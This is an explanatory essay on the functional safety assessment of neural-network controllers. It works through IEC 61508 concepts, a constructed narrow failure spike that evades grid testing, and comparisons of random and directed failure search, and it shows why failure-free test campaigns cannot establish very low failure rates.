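# Corner Cases of Learned Controllers: Numerical Testing and Systematic Methods in Functional Safety Assessment

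## What functional safety assessment asks of a learned controller

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by an engineer. It takes in sensor readings and sets the actuators of a machine, a vehicle or an industrial process. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between, and training sets the coefficients. In functional safety assessment, engineers judge whether a control system will act correctly when people's safety depends on it. A learned controller may act dangerously on a few untested inputs, even after engineers have run it on a very large number of others and checked every result. The main questions are therefore how much such tests prove and which other kinds of evidence can make up for what they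 leave out.

### From three parameters to millions

An electronic thermostat compares the measured room temperature with the one the occupant has chosen and opens the radiator valve according to the difference. The sensor registers the resulting change, and the thermostat corrects again. Control engineers call the thermostat the controller, and the room and its radiator the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other over time. An open window is a disturbance. No real loop holds its target exactly, and *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) lists building temperature among the processes that nobody can regulate without some overshoot, settling time and oscillation.

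The most common controller in such loops is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. It computes the error e, which is the target minus the measurement, and sets the actuator to

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

A PID controller's first term reacts to the present error, the second to accumulated past errors, and the third to where the error is heading. An engineer tunes three constants and knows roughly what each one does. Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, attribute the PID controller's popularity to this understanding, but add that the controller handles nonlinear processes poorly.

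A neural network can be used in a control loop in several ways, and the consequences for safety differ considerably. If the network only proposes the three constants before the heating goes into service, an ordinary PID controller still runs the plant, and Schöning and Pfisterer consider the usual safety evaluation sufficient. If the network keeps changing the constants while the plant runs, nobody can simulate every possible behaviour, and they advise against this for time-critical and safety-critical processes. A network can also replace the PID controller and compute the actuator command directly from the target and the sensor readings. It can handle many sensors and several targets at once, which conventional designs do poorly, but it lacks the three constants that can be inspected in a PID controller.

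Both papers call a network with fewer than four million parameters "lightweight". A controller may need far fewer, but even a few hundred are too many for an engineer to say what each one does to the valve. A network can also respond gently in one temperature range and violently in the next, so measurements in the first range do not rule out a violent response in the second. A PID controller applies the same linear rule everywhere until the valve is fully open or shut, so its behaviour at a few points determines its behaviour at all the others. What a network does in a given range depends largely on its training data. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that data from edge cases are rare and expensive to collect. The training set is therefore likely to contain few examples of some conditions where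 safety may depend on them.

### Hazard, risk and the safety function

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for functional safety, and many industry-specific standards build on it. Its official introduction, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". One example is a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same danger, but it is not an example of functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

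A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The IEC introduction gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might find that the blade has to stop within one second once an operator lifts the cover by more than 5 mm. This requirement describes a safety function, which is what the system must do to avoid the harm. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how severe an injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often people lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. This dependability is called safety integrity. IEC 61508 grades it in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with its own numerical limit on dangerous failures.

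So the first thing an assessor needs to know about a learned controller is whether any safety function rests on it. If a separate cut-out shuts off the boiler whenever the water gets too hot, the cut-out carries the safety function, and an odd command from the network may mean no more than a cold room. If nothing stands between the network and the burner, the controller is itself a safety-related system and needs the safety integrity that the risk assessment demands. Hess and colleagues write the acceptance criterion, the level below which the risk has to stay, as a product:

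A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

In the boiler example, R_HB, the rate of hazardous behaviour, is how often the controller calls for full heat when the water is already hot. The other three factors are the probability that this leads to a critical event such as overheating, the probability that nothing brings the event under control (which a cut-out lowers), and the probability that someone then suffers severe harm. A better controller lowers R_HB, and tests of the controller are mostly meant to show that R_HB is small.

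The calculation holds only inside the operational design domain, the specified conditions under which the system is supposed to operate safely. For the boiler, these might be ranges of outdoor temperature and water pressure.

### Random and systematic failures

The standard treats random hardware failures, such as a valve wearing out, very differently from systematic failures, such as a valve being specified wrongly. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation in the hardware. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, officially defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like can eliminate. Ron Bell, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, lists "some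 particular combination of inputs" among the typical triggers.

The border between systematic and random failures is not perfectly sharp. Olwen Morgan's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the definitions "more than a little mystifying" and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. But the doubtful cases are in the hardware, and a trained network is not one of them. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same input gives the same command every time. If the command is dangerous on some small range of inputs, that range is a systematic fault, which exists from the day training ends. The systematic failure happens when the plant gives the controller an input in that range.

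An engineer can estimate how often valves fail by running a thousand of them for a year, but a thousand copies of a network are the same network, so testing more copies adds nothing. Repeating a test on exactly the same input adds nothing either, because the controller will pass every time and any failing region nearby will remain undetected. On a physical rig, sensor noise changes the input slightly between runs, so repetition does explore a little of the surrounding region. Duplicating the network also fails to provide the protection that redundancy gives against random hardware failures. Bell explains that duplicated parts with the same specification error fail at the same moment, as would two identical networks receiving the same readings. A second channel of a different design may help, although Bell reports doubts about this for software, since most mistakes are in the specification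 that both channels share.

The one advantage of systematic failures is that they are reproducible. According to definitions collected in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an engineer can reproduce a systematic failure at will by applying the same conditions again, but maintenance that leaves the design unchanged will usually not correct it. Correcting a network normally means retraining it. This can change weights that affect its behavior everywhere, so fixing one region doesn't guarantee that its behavior in others is unchanged.

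IEC 61508 does not use a measured failure rate for systematic failures, because there is no wear to measure. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the certification consultancy exida, recounts that the standards committees decided to include random failures in the probabilistic analysis and leave out systematic ones. Developers have to prevent systematic faults by the way they work. Bell describes how the draft standard addressed this with tables of techniques for each phase of development. The table for software design lists formal methods (mathematical specification and proof), semi-formal methods, structured design methods, modular construction, and design and coding standards. It grades each technique for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended.

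Those techniques suit software that people write. A coding standard can govern the short program that multiplies the inputs by the weights, but it doesn't address whether the weights are any good. A modular approach requires parts with separate functions, which a trained network rarely has. However, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 brings some classes of AI software under the standard, partly by reference to a separate technical specification.

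Hess and colleagues note that the main automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, while its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the function is not good enough. Car makers could classify a network's bad region under either standard. The choice affects the paperwork more than the engineering, since the network fails on the same inputs either way.

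### Corner cases, test cases and two senses of "systematic"

A corner case is an input, a state or a sequence of events on which the controller violates a safety requirement. Such cases are often rare or confined to a small region of the possible inputs. A numerical test case is one specific input, or one simulated run, whose outcome a tester computes and checks. For example, a tester might set the water temperature to 78 °C and the target to 60 °C, and pass the controller on that case if the burner command is below 10 per cent. Systematic assessment covers a stated set of cases by construction, through structured test selection, analysis or proof. For example, an assessor might show that the burner command stays below 10 per cent for every water temperature between 75 and 95 °C and every target the occupant can choose.

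The word "systematic" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur, while a systematic assessment is a methodical one. When Hess and colleagues write that validation under the standards relies largely on systematic testing, they mean methodical testing, which may or may not find systematic failures.

### The problem as stated in 2022 and 2023

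Schöning and colleagues wrote in 2022 that controllers consisting entirely of a network "can no longer be evaluated entirely", and that poles and extreme values can go unnoticed even when a tester works methodically through predefined input ranges. A year later, Schöning and Pfisterer wrote more mildly that judging such a controller by testing alone "becomes challenging" and that poles and other anomalies may go unnoticed. In the abstract, they more bluntly attribute the distrust of AI in control loops to a set of parameters that "defy complete testing".

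Exhaustive testing would have to cover every possible input, and the set of inputs is infinite even for a PID controller, which accepts any real-valued error. The parameters are fixed after training and nobody tests them one by one, but they determine how much the controller's response can vary between two tested inputs. The response can vary very little with a PID controller's three constants and linear rule, but it may vary a great deal with a million weights.

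"Pole" is also a loose word here. In mathematics, a pole is a point near which a function grows without limit. An ordinary network with finite weights has none, because its output stays bounded on any bounded range of inputs. It can still have a narrow, steep peak, which could command full heat at the wrong input and endanger someone next to the boiler. If "pole" means such a peak, the claim is plausible, but neither paper trains a controller and shows a peak that a methodical test campaign missed. Evidence that this happens, and how easily, has to come from elsewhere.

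Schöning and Pfisterer argue that a controller made only of a deep network "may not be a viable option" because nobody can yet explain what such a network does. They propose designs in which a conventional controller either serves as a fallback or produces the main output, which the network adjusts within fixed limits. In the longer term, they hope researchers will find a way to compute and represent a network's whole "solution space", so that assessment could proceed systematically and "not by a very high number of numerical test cases".

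Systematic methods differ in which cases they cover, which is why systematic evaluation can miss the anomalies even though systematic assessment is the remedy. A tester who steps through the water temperature one degree at a time is methodical but covers only a list of points. An analysis that bounds the burner command over the whole temperature range also covers everything between those points. Most of the disagreement about methods is about how large a set each one can cover and how much effort that takes.

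### Why engineers rely on numerical tests

Numerical testing is still useful. A test can run the actual program on the actual processor, including its rounding errors, its delays and any mistakes made in converting the network for the target hardware. A proof about the network on paper may not cover those. A test also needs no mathematical model of the network, because the tester only compares outputs with the requirement, which works equally well for a thousand parameters or a billion. Tests find faults, including ordinary ones like a sensor with the wrong sign or a temperature in the wrong unit, long before anyone needs to consider narrow peaks. A failed test is hard to dispute, because it gives the engineer a concrete input to replay, both to study the fault and to check whether the repair worked.

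The gap between what people can test and what a system can do existed before neural networks. IEC's 2005 introduction says that the complexity of electronic safety systems makes it impossible in practice to test all possible behaviour, "although testing is still essential". Bell likewise says that engineers came to regard testing as necessary but not sufficient for the computer-based systems of the 1980s. With hand-written software, a reviewer can fill part of the gap by reading the code and asking why each branch is there. The reviewer of a trained network has the training data, test results and weights, but no hand-written logic to examine in this way.

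## How a large test set can miss a corner case

A narrow peak of the kind that Schöning and colleagues worry about is easy to construct. Take a controller with one input, x, which is the plant's deviation from its target on a scale from −1 to 1. The controller sends the actuator the command

u(x) = −0.5x + 3000 · [r(x − 0.3005) − 2r(x − 0.301) + r(x − 0.3015)]

and the safety requirement is u ≤ 1. The function r is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units make up the bracket and two more can supply the term −0.5x, so the controller is a neural network, though a tiny one.

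Almost everywhere, the bracket is zero and the controller behaves sensibly. When x is positive, the boiler water is too hot, and −0.5x turns the burner down in proportion. At x = 0.3005 the first unit switches on and the bracket starts to rise. At 0.301 the second unit, with its weight of −2, makes it fall equally steeply, and at 0.3015 the third unit levels it off at zero. The result is a triangular spike 0.001 wide and, after multiplication by 3,000, 1.5 high. At its tip the command is −0.1505 + 1.5 = 1.3495, so the controller commands more heat than the requirement ever allows, even though the water is already too hot.

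Suppose a tester covers the whole range in steps of 0.002, which takes 1,001 tests, and they all pass. The two tests nearest the spike are at 0.300 and 0.302, one on each side of it, and the commands there are −0.150 and −0.151. Every recorded command lies exactly on the line −0.5x and none is above 0.5, so an engineer who plotted the results would see what looks like a perfect proportional controller.

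The tester was somewhat unlucky, since steps of 0.001 happen to put a test at exactly 0.301, which fails. But the command exceeds 1 only between about 0.30088 and 0.30112, an interval about 0.00023 wide. A grid with steps of 0.001 and a random starting point would land in it less than a quarter of the time. To guarantee a hit wherever the grid starts, the tester needs steps smaller than the interval, or about 8,600 tests. The tester can't calculate that number without knowing the interval's width.

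The violating interval is 0.00023 long, in a range of length 2, so a uniformly random test hits it with probability p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, wherever the interval lies. The probability that N independent tests all miss is (1 − p)^N. This is 89 per cent for 1,001 tests and falls to 5 per cent only after about 25,700. A grid that is certain to hit the interval needs only a third as many tests, because random tests bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others.

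### More inputs and longer runs

A computer can evaluate a small network 25,700 times in a fraction of a second, so with one input, random testing is likely to miss the spike only if it stops early. Suppose instead that the controller has three inputs and gives the dangerous command only when each input falls in its own window of this width. One random test then has a probability of p³, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², of finding the failure. A billion random tests would have about a 0.16 per cent chance of finding it.

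Grids have the same problem. With k points per axis and n inputs, a full grid has kⁿ tests. At 8,600 points per axis and a million evaluations per second, two inputs need 74 million tests, which take a little over a minute. Three inputs need about 640 billion tests, which take about a week, and four inputs would take more than 170 years.

In practice, testers use far fewer points per axis. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One experimental version consists of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which advise the aircraft whether and how to turn. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a grid of 2,662,704 inputs for such a network, made up of every combination of the values chosen for each axis. The grid averages only about 19 values per axis. Doubling the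 number of values on every axis would multiply the number of tests by 32, to 85 million, and still leave wide gaps.

For a walking robot, even the coarsest grid has too many points to test. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested a simulated humanoid whose starting posture and motion take 47 numbers to describe. Using only two values for each number gives 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ (misprinted in the paper as 10¹¹). Running them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,500 years.

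In a closed loop, the outcome of a run depends on the starting state and on the disturbance at every later step. If the disturbance can take ten values at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences for every starting state. This number overstates the difficulty, since many sequences have almost the same effect. A boiler, for example, responds slowly and averages out brief disturbances. A single run also passes through many inputs, so it has many chances to hit a narrow region. However, a controller that works well keeps the plant near its target, so most of these inputs come from the same small part of the range.

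The tester often can't choose the readings either. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that an autonomous vehicle's sensor signals are high-dimensional and depend on the vehicle's earlier actions, so realistic ones have to come from a simulation. Even with the one-input controller, a tester of the closed loop can't set x to 0.301 directly, but has to find a starting state and a series of disturbances that bring the plant into the interval at a moment when the controller reads its sensor.

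### Where a trained network could get a spike

The spike was built by hand, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce anything so neat. It proves that a network can pass a large, methodical test and still be dangerous, but it is not evidence that this often happens with trained networks. There are several reasons to think it sometimes might.

Training checks the network only where there are data. If the training set consisted of the 1,001 grid points, each with the correct command −0.5x, the spiked controller and the plain line would both have a training error of exactly zero. Training methods may favour the line because it is simpler, but the data do not rule out the spike. The gaps between data points are also likely to be widest around edge cases, where data are scarce.

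A deep network can produce steep slopes without extreme weights. The spike rises at a slope of about 3,000, which looks artificial when only three units produce it. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the previous layer's output, and the factors multiply. Six layers that each amplify by a factor of four give a slope of 4,096.

A ReLU network also has many places where its slope can change. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network is a linear function. The spiked controller has four linear pieces. A single layer of 300 ReLU units can divide a five-dimensional input space into as many as 20 billion pieces, and deeper networks may produce more. Trained networks probably have far fewer pieces than the maximum, and neighbouring pieces often have similar slopes. Still, 2.7 million test points could easily miss some pieces entirely.

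Controllers trained by trial and error have an additional problem, because a rare failure may barely affect the average reward. In reinforcement learning, a controller (called an agent in this field) acts in a simulation for many runs, or episodes, and training adjusts it to increase its average reward. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even if the humanoid received no reward for an episode in which it fell, eliminating falls would raise the average by less than 0.001 per cent. A near miss may also earn the same reward as an easy success. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, Lin and colleagues found that every successful run received the same reward.

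### How narrow real failure regions are

The ACAS Xu networks provide some of the best evidence, and it is mixed. *DeepSafe* (2017) started from 2,662,704 labelled inputs to one of the networks and grouped neighbouring inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters. Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of ReLU networks, then searched inside the clusters for inputs to which the network gave a different advisory. It found some in six clusters. The network therefore deviated between the points of a very large set, much as in the constructed example. But ACAS Xu experts judged these inputs to be small-range or border cases of no great importance, so a narrow region of deviation isn't necessarily dangerous.

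Other failures in the same family of networks cover a larger share of the input space. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the term violation rate for the probability that a uniformly random input violates a requirement. The spiked controller's violation rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate one standard benchmark property, and one of them has a violation rate of at least 2.35 per cent. At that rate, about 126 random tests would find a violation with 95 per cent probability.

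For many networks, the failure rate is not known precisely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computed guaranteed bounds for nine of the ACAS Xu networks, assuming inputs that follow a bell curve. One network is unsafe on at least 2.8 per cent of such inputs. For another, the method found no unsafe region but couldn't rule out a rate of up to 2.7 per cent. A third has a rate between 0.006 and 4.6 per cent, so its failure could turn up in any serious test or be about half as likely as the spike.

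These rates measure volume, and with many inputs a region can have a tiny volume without being narrow. The humanoid that Lin and colleagues tested failed in 112 of 100,000 random runs. A single box with this probability in the 47-dimensional space of starting conditions could cover 87 per cent of the range of every input. The actual failures don't form a box, but in the two inputs where they cluster most, they lie mainly in two opposite corners rather than in a narrow spike. The three-input example above is close to a worst case because its failure region is extremely narrow along every axis.

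Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of controllers for three simpler tasks, trained with eight algorithms, using up to 100,000 tests for each controller. Most prominently, they found blocks of neighbouring failures, typically where the task was hardest, for example where the cart was already moving fast at the start. They also found isolated failures, surrounded by successes, in unexpected places. In the two tasks with only two starting values, 100,000 evenly spread tests are about 0.3 per cent of each value's range apart, so an isolated failure there suggests a failure region not much wider than that. Trained controllers therefore seem to have small failure regions, but these tests are too coarse to show whether any are as narrow as the spike, whose interval is 0.012 per cent of its range.

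### Random tests against directed ones

A better-informed search for failures in the same controller can reveal what random testing misses. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early, well-documented experiment of this kind. They trained two controllers in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joint movements upright, starting from randomly chosen standing postures, and failed if the head dropped below a certain height.

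The random method drew tracks or postures from the distribution that defined each task and ran the controller until it failed. For the directed method, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They used failures from early in the controller's training, when failures are much more common. The method drew many starting conditions, ran the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it found a failure. Predicting the risk takes almost no computation compared with running the simulation.

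For the median of five humanoid controllers, the random method needed about 110,000 episodes to find a failure and the directed method needed 33. In driving, the figures were 1,000 and 5. The humanoid result is more worrying because training had taken only about 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran that many random episodes would still have had a 6 or 7 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and testers usually run far fewer. The random search took 77 hours of computing time on average to find one fall, and the directed search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

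Uesato and colleagues then used both methods to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid controllers saved at different stages of training. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The directed method quickly found failures in the weaker ones and picked a controller that was more than three times as reliable.

The advantage depends on an assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that the finished controller fails in similar ways to its predecessors. A simpler method, which only repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, shows the risk. It often did much better than random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid controller, because the controller had learned to handle those conditions and still failed on others. If a controller's only remaining failure were an isolated spike that had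 never caused a failure in training, the training records would contain no evidence of it.

That experiment is eight years old, and more recent comparisons are less one-sided. Lin and colleagues compared random testing with five other methods on four tasks, repeating each search 20 times. One of the five, Prior Random Testing, was their own. It places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones and gives priority to the conditions that an engineer expects to be hardest. They also checked that the hardest conditions were solvable, so that failures were the controller's fault. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

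| Task | Starting values varied | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | Least efficient of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 164 | 533 | 70 | 836 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | over 96,000 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 2.4 to 8 times fewer tests than random testing, a real saving but far less than a factor of 3,100. In Cart Pole, the other four methods all did worse than random testing. The three that rely mainly on the reward did worst, since the reward is the same for every success and so can't guide their search. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, a method that learns to generate test cases found no failures in 100,000 tests in 19 of its 20 searches, because it had concentrated on the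 wrong part of the range. Another method found a failure in the same controller after 96 tests on average, because low rewards surrounded the failures and led the search to them.

The choice of controllers limits what these results can show. Lin and colleagues retrained each one until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. Random testing could therefore find failures in all of them, and a controller that had a spike but passed all 100,000 tests would have been excluded. The humanoid also failed more than a hundred times as often as the one from 2018, which leaves much less room for improvement.

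Comparisons can also overstate how well directed methods perform. *DreamTest* (2026) gives two reasons. Some evaluations use failures recorded during training, which may no longer occur in the finished controller, and some start a search from known failures and then count those failures again. *DreamTest* therefore runs every case on the finished controller and counts only new failures. Under these rules, its directed method still finds more failures on average than its competitors on all three benchmarks. The first problem doesn't affect the 2018 figures, which count only failures of the finished controller.

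### When dense testing is enough

Random testing may be enough for a controller with few inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares it with several kinds of fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of varied test inputs. Random testing outperformed many of the more elaborate methods and did especially well on simpler tasks with few dimensions. QDFuzz, which deliberately looks for different kinds of failure, outperformed random testing in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator with many more possible situations. Random testing did well on the simpler tasks partly because their controllers tended to be less robust, and any method can easily find frequent failures. The paper still recommends keeping random testing as a baseline, and the results of Lin and colleagues support this.

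Dense testing is practical when a controller has one input. A million evenly spaced tests of the spiked controller take about a second and put more than a hundred points inside the violating interval. They would still hit a spike a hundred times narrower. Two inputs are also manageable if the failure region is about as wide as this one. But the tester has to count everything that affects the outcome as an input. A thermostat that reads one temperature and remembers the previous reading has two inputs. If the requirement concerns the room's temperature over the next hour, the outdoor temperature and the state of the window count as well.

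A smooth controller is easier still to test, because its command can't change much between neighbouring tests. With a proven limit on the slope, a grid of tests can amount to a proof. Engineers routinely rely on smoothness when they test conventional controllers, usually with good reason, since they know the formula. With a network, they need to establish smoothness separately, for example from the weights. Test results alone can't establish it, since the 1,001 commands recorded from the spiked controller lie on a straight line despite the spike.

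## What a failure-free test campaign proves statistically

A tester who has seen no failures can still calculate an upper limit on how often the controller fails. Suppose that each test is a random sample of the situations the controller will meet in service, and that the controller fails dangerously in a fraction p of them. Then N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean result would have been only 5 per cent likely:

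(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If N independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on p, the probability of failure per test, is about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were larger, the campaign would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N.

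After 1,001 random tests without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is 0.3 per cent. The spiked controller meets this limit even though it still has the spike, because its p is about 25 times smaller than the limit.

The 95 per cent describes the test method, not the probability that a controller that passed is good. A tester who applies the rule to many controllers will wrongly accept at most about one in 20 of the bad ones. The probability that a controller that passed is good also depends on the proportion of good controllers among those tested. If nearly all were bad, most of those that passed could be bad too.

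### From tests to years

IEC 61508 assigns each safety integrity level (SIL) a range of failure probabilities or rates. For a function that rarely has to act, such as a boiler cut-out, the range is for the probability of failing when needed, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for SIL 3. A controller acts all the time, so its range is in dangerous failures per hour. A table from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2 and an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3.

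If failures come at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the same steps as before give a 95 per cent upper bound on λ of about 3/T. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed to conclude, with that confidence, that λ is below the upper limit of each level.

| Level | Failures per demand, upper limit | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour, upper limit | Failure-free hours needed | Years for a single unit |
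|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

A thousand boilers, each in a different house, could accumulate the operating hours needed for SIL 3 in 3.4 years. Running copies of the network helps here because each copy is exposed to different weather and occupants.

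Strictly speaking, these rates apply to random hardware failures, not to systematic ones like a network's. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) nevertheless proposes giving the network a share of the whole system's tolerable failure rate, on the grounds that AI is non-deterministic. That is wrong for a network with frozen weights. A better justification is that the network's surroundings supply its inputs more or less at random, so its failures also occur at random times. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's software part recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

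### The classic results

Butler and Finelli of NASA made the argument about inputs arriving at random in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered aircraft, for which a typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so to meet the requirement it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

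Engineers at the time hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

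*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained why the last bugs take so long to find. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often, and fixing each one helps less. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command and control system, the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054 units. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining a network on the failures that testers find probably has a similar effect, since tests hit the largest failure regions first.

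They also concluded that after a period without failures, an observer with no other information should expect even odds of another failure-free period at least as long. A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and an engineer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

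The best-known version of the argument is about cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but then a car slightly more deadly than a human driver would pass half the time. And if the cars do cause some deaths, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion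 miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

In a mailing-list post titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) objected that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and air bags will protect people in driverless cars too. About a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers. The objection also holds only if a driverless car's crashes are no more deadly than a human driver's. A network that crashed rarely but at full speed could pass Bishop's test and still kill more people. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that the limit from prior testing is not low enough for avionics.

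### Simulated hours are cheap

Most testers of learned controllers use simulations, which can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, and found that 1.3 years of testing would meet even the aircraft requirement. They didn't think faster testing would help with flight control, which needs at least ten inputs a second. They also pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

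A boiler responds slowly, and simulating one takes little computing. A simulation that runs 10,000 times faster than the real boiler on each of 100 processors covers the 3,400 years needed for SIL 3 in about 30 hours. Simulated testing is feasible even for the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained. Showing that such a humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 episodes would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall, or roughly 230 hours of computing at the speed of their experiment.

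A tester can simulate 3,400 years of operation, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated boiler in simulated weather. If the simulation doesn't include sticking valves or drifting sensors, the controller is never tested against them, however long the simulation runs.

### What the 3/N rule assumes

The rule requires tests that resemble real use in both the kinds of situation and how often each occurs. If every situation occurs in service at most c times as often as it did in the tests, the limit rises from 3/N to 3c/N. If a situation occurs in service but never occurred in the tests, c is infinite and there is no limit. For example, the occupants might add a solar panel that feeds hot water into the tank, exposing the controller to temperatures that no test included. The engineer could learn nothing about its response to those temperatures from a million earlier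 passes.

A controller in a closed loop can cause such a shift by itself. Braband and Schäbe suggest collecting test cases by running a network alongside the working system without giving it control. This works well for a network that recognises signals or obstacles, because its outputs don't affect what the camera records next. It is less convincing for a boiler controller, because the old controller keeps the water near its target during the trial and the network receives only the resulting readings. Once the network takes over, its commands determine the readings and may lead the plant into states that the old controller always avoided.

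Tests must be independent to count separately. A controller that reads its sensors every second handles 86,400 readings a day, but they all share the same day's weather and occupants. Counting each reading as a test would make the limit far too low. The tester should count separate runs instead, and even runs on consecutive days may be too similar. Braband and Schäbe likewise warn against resampling recorded data, which enlarges the sample without adding new cases.

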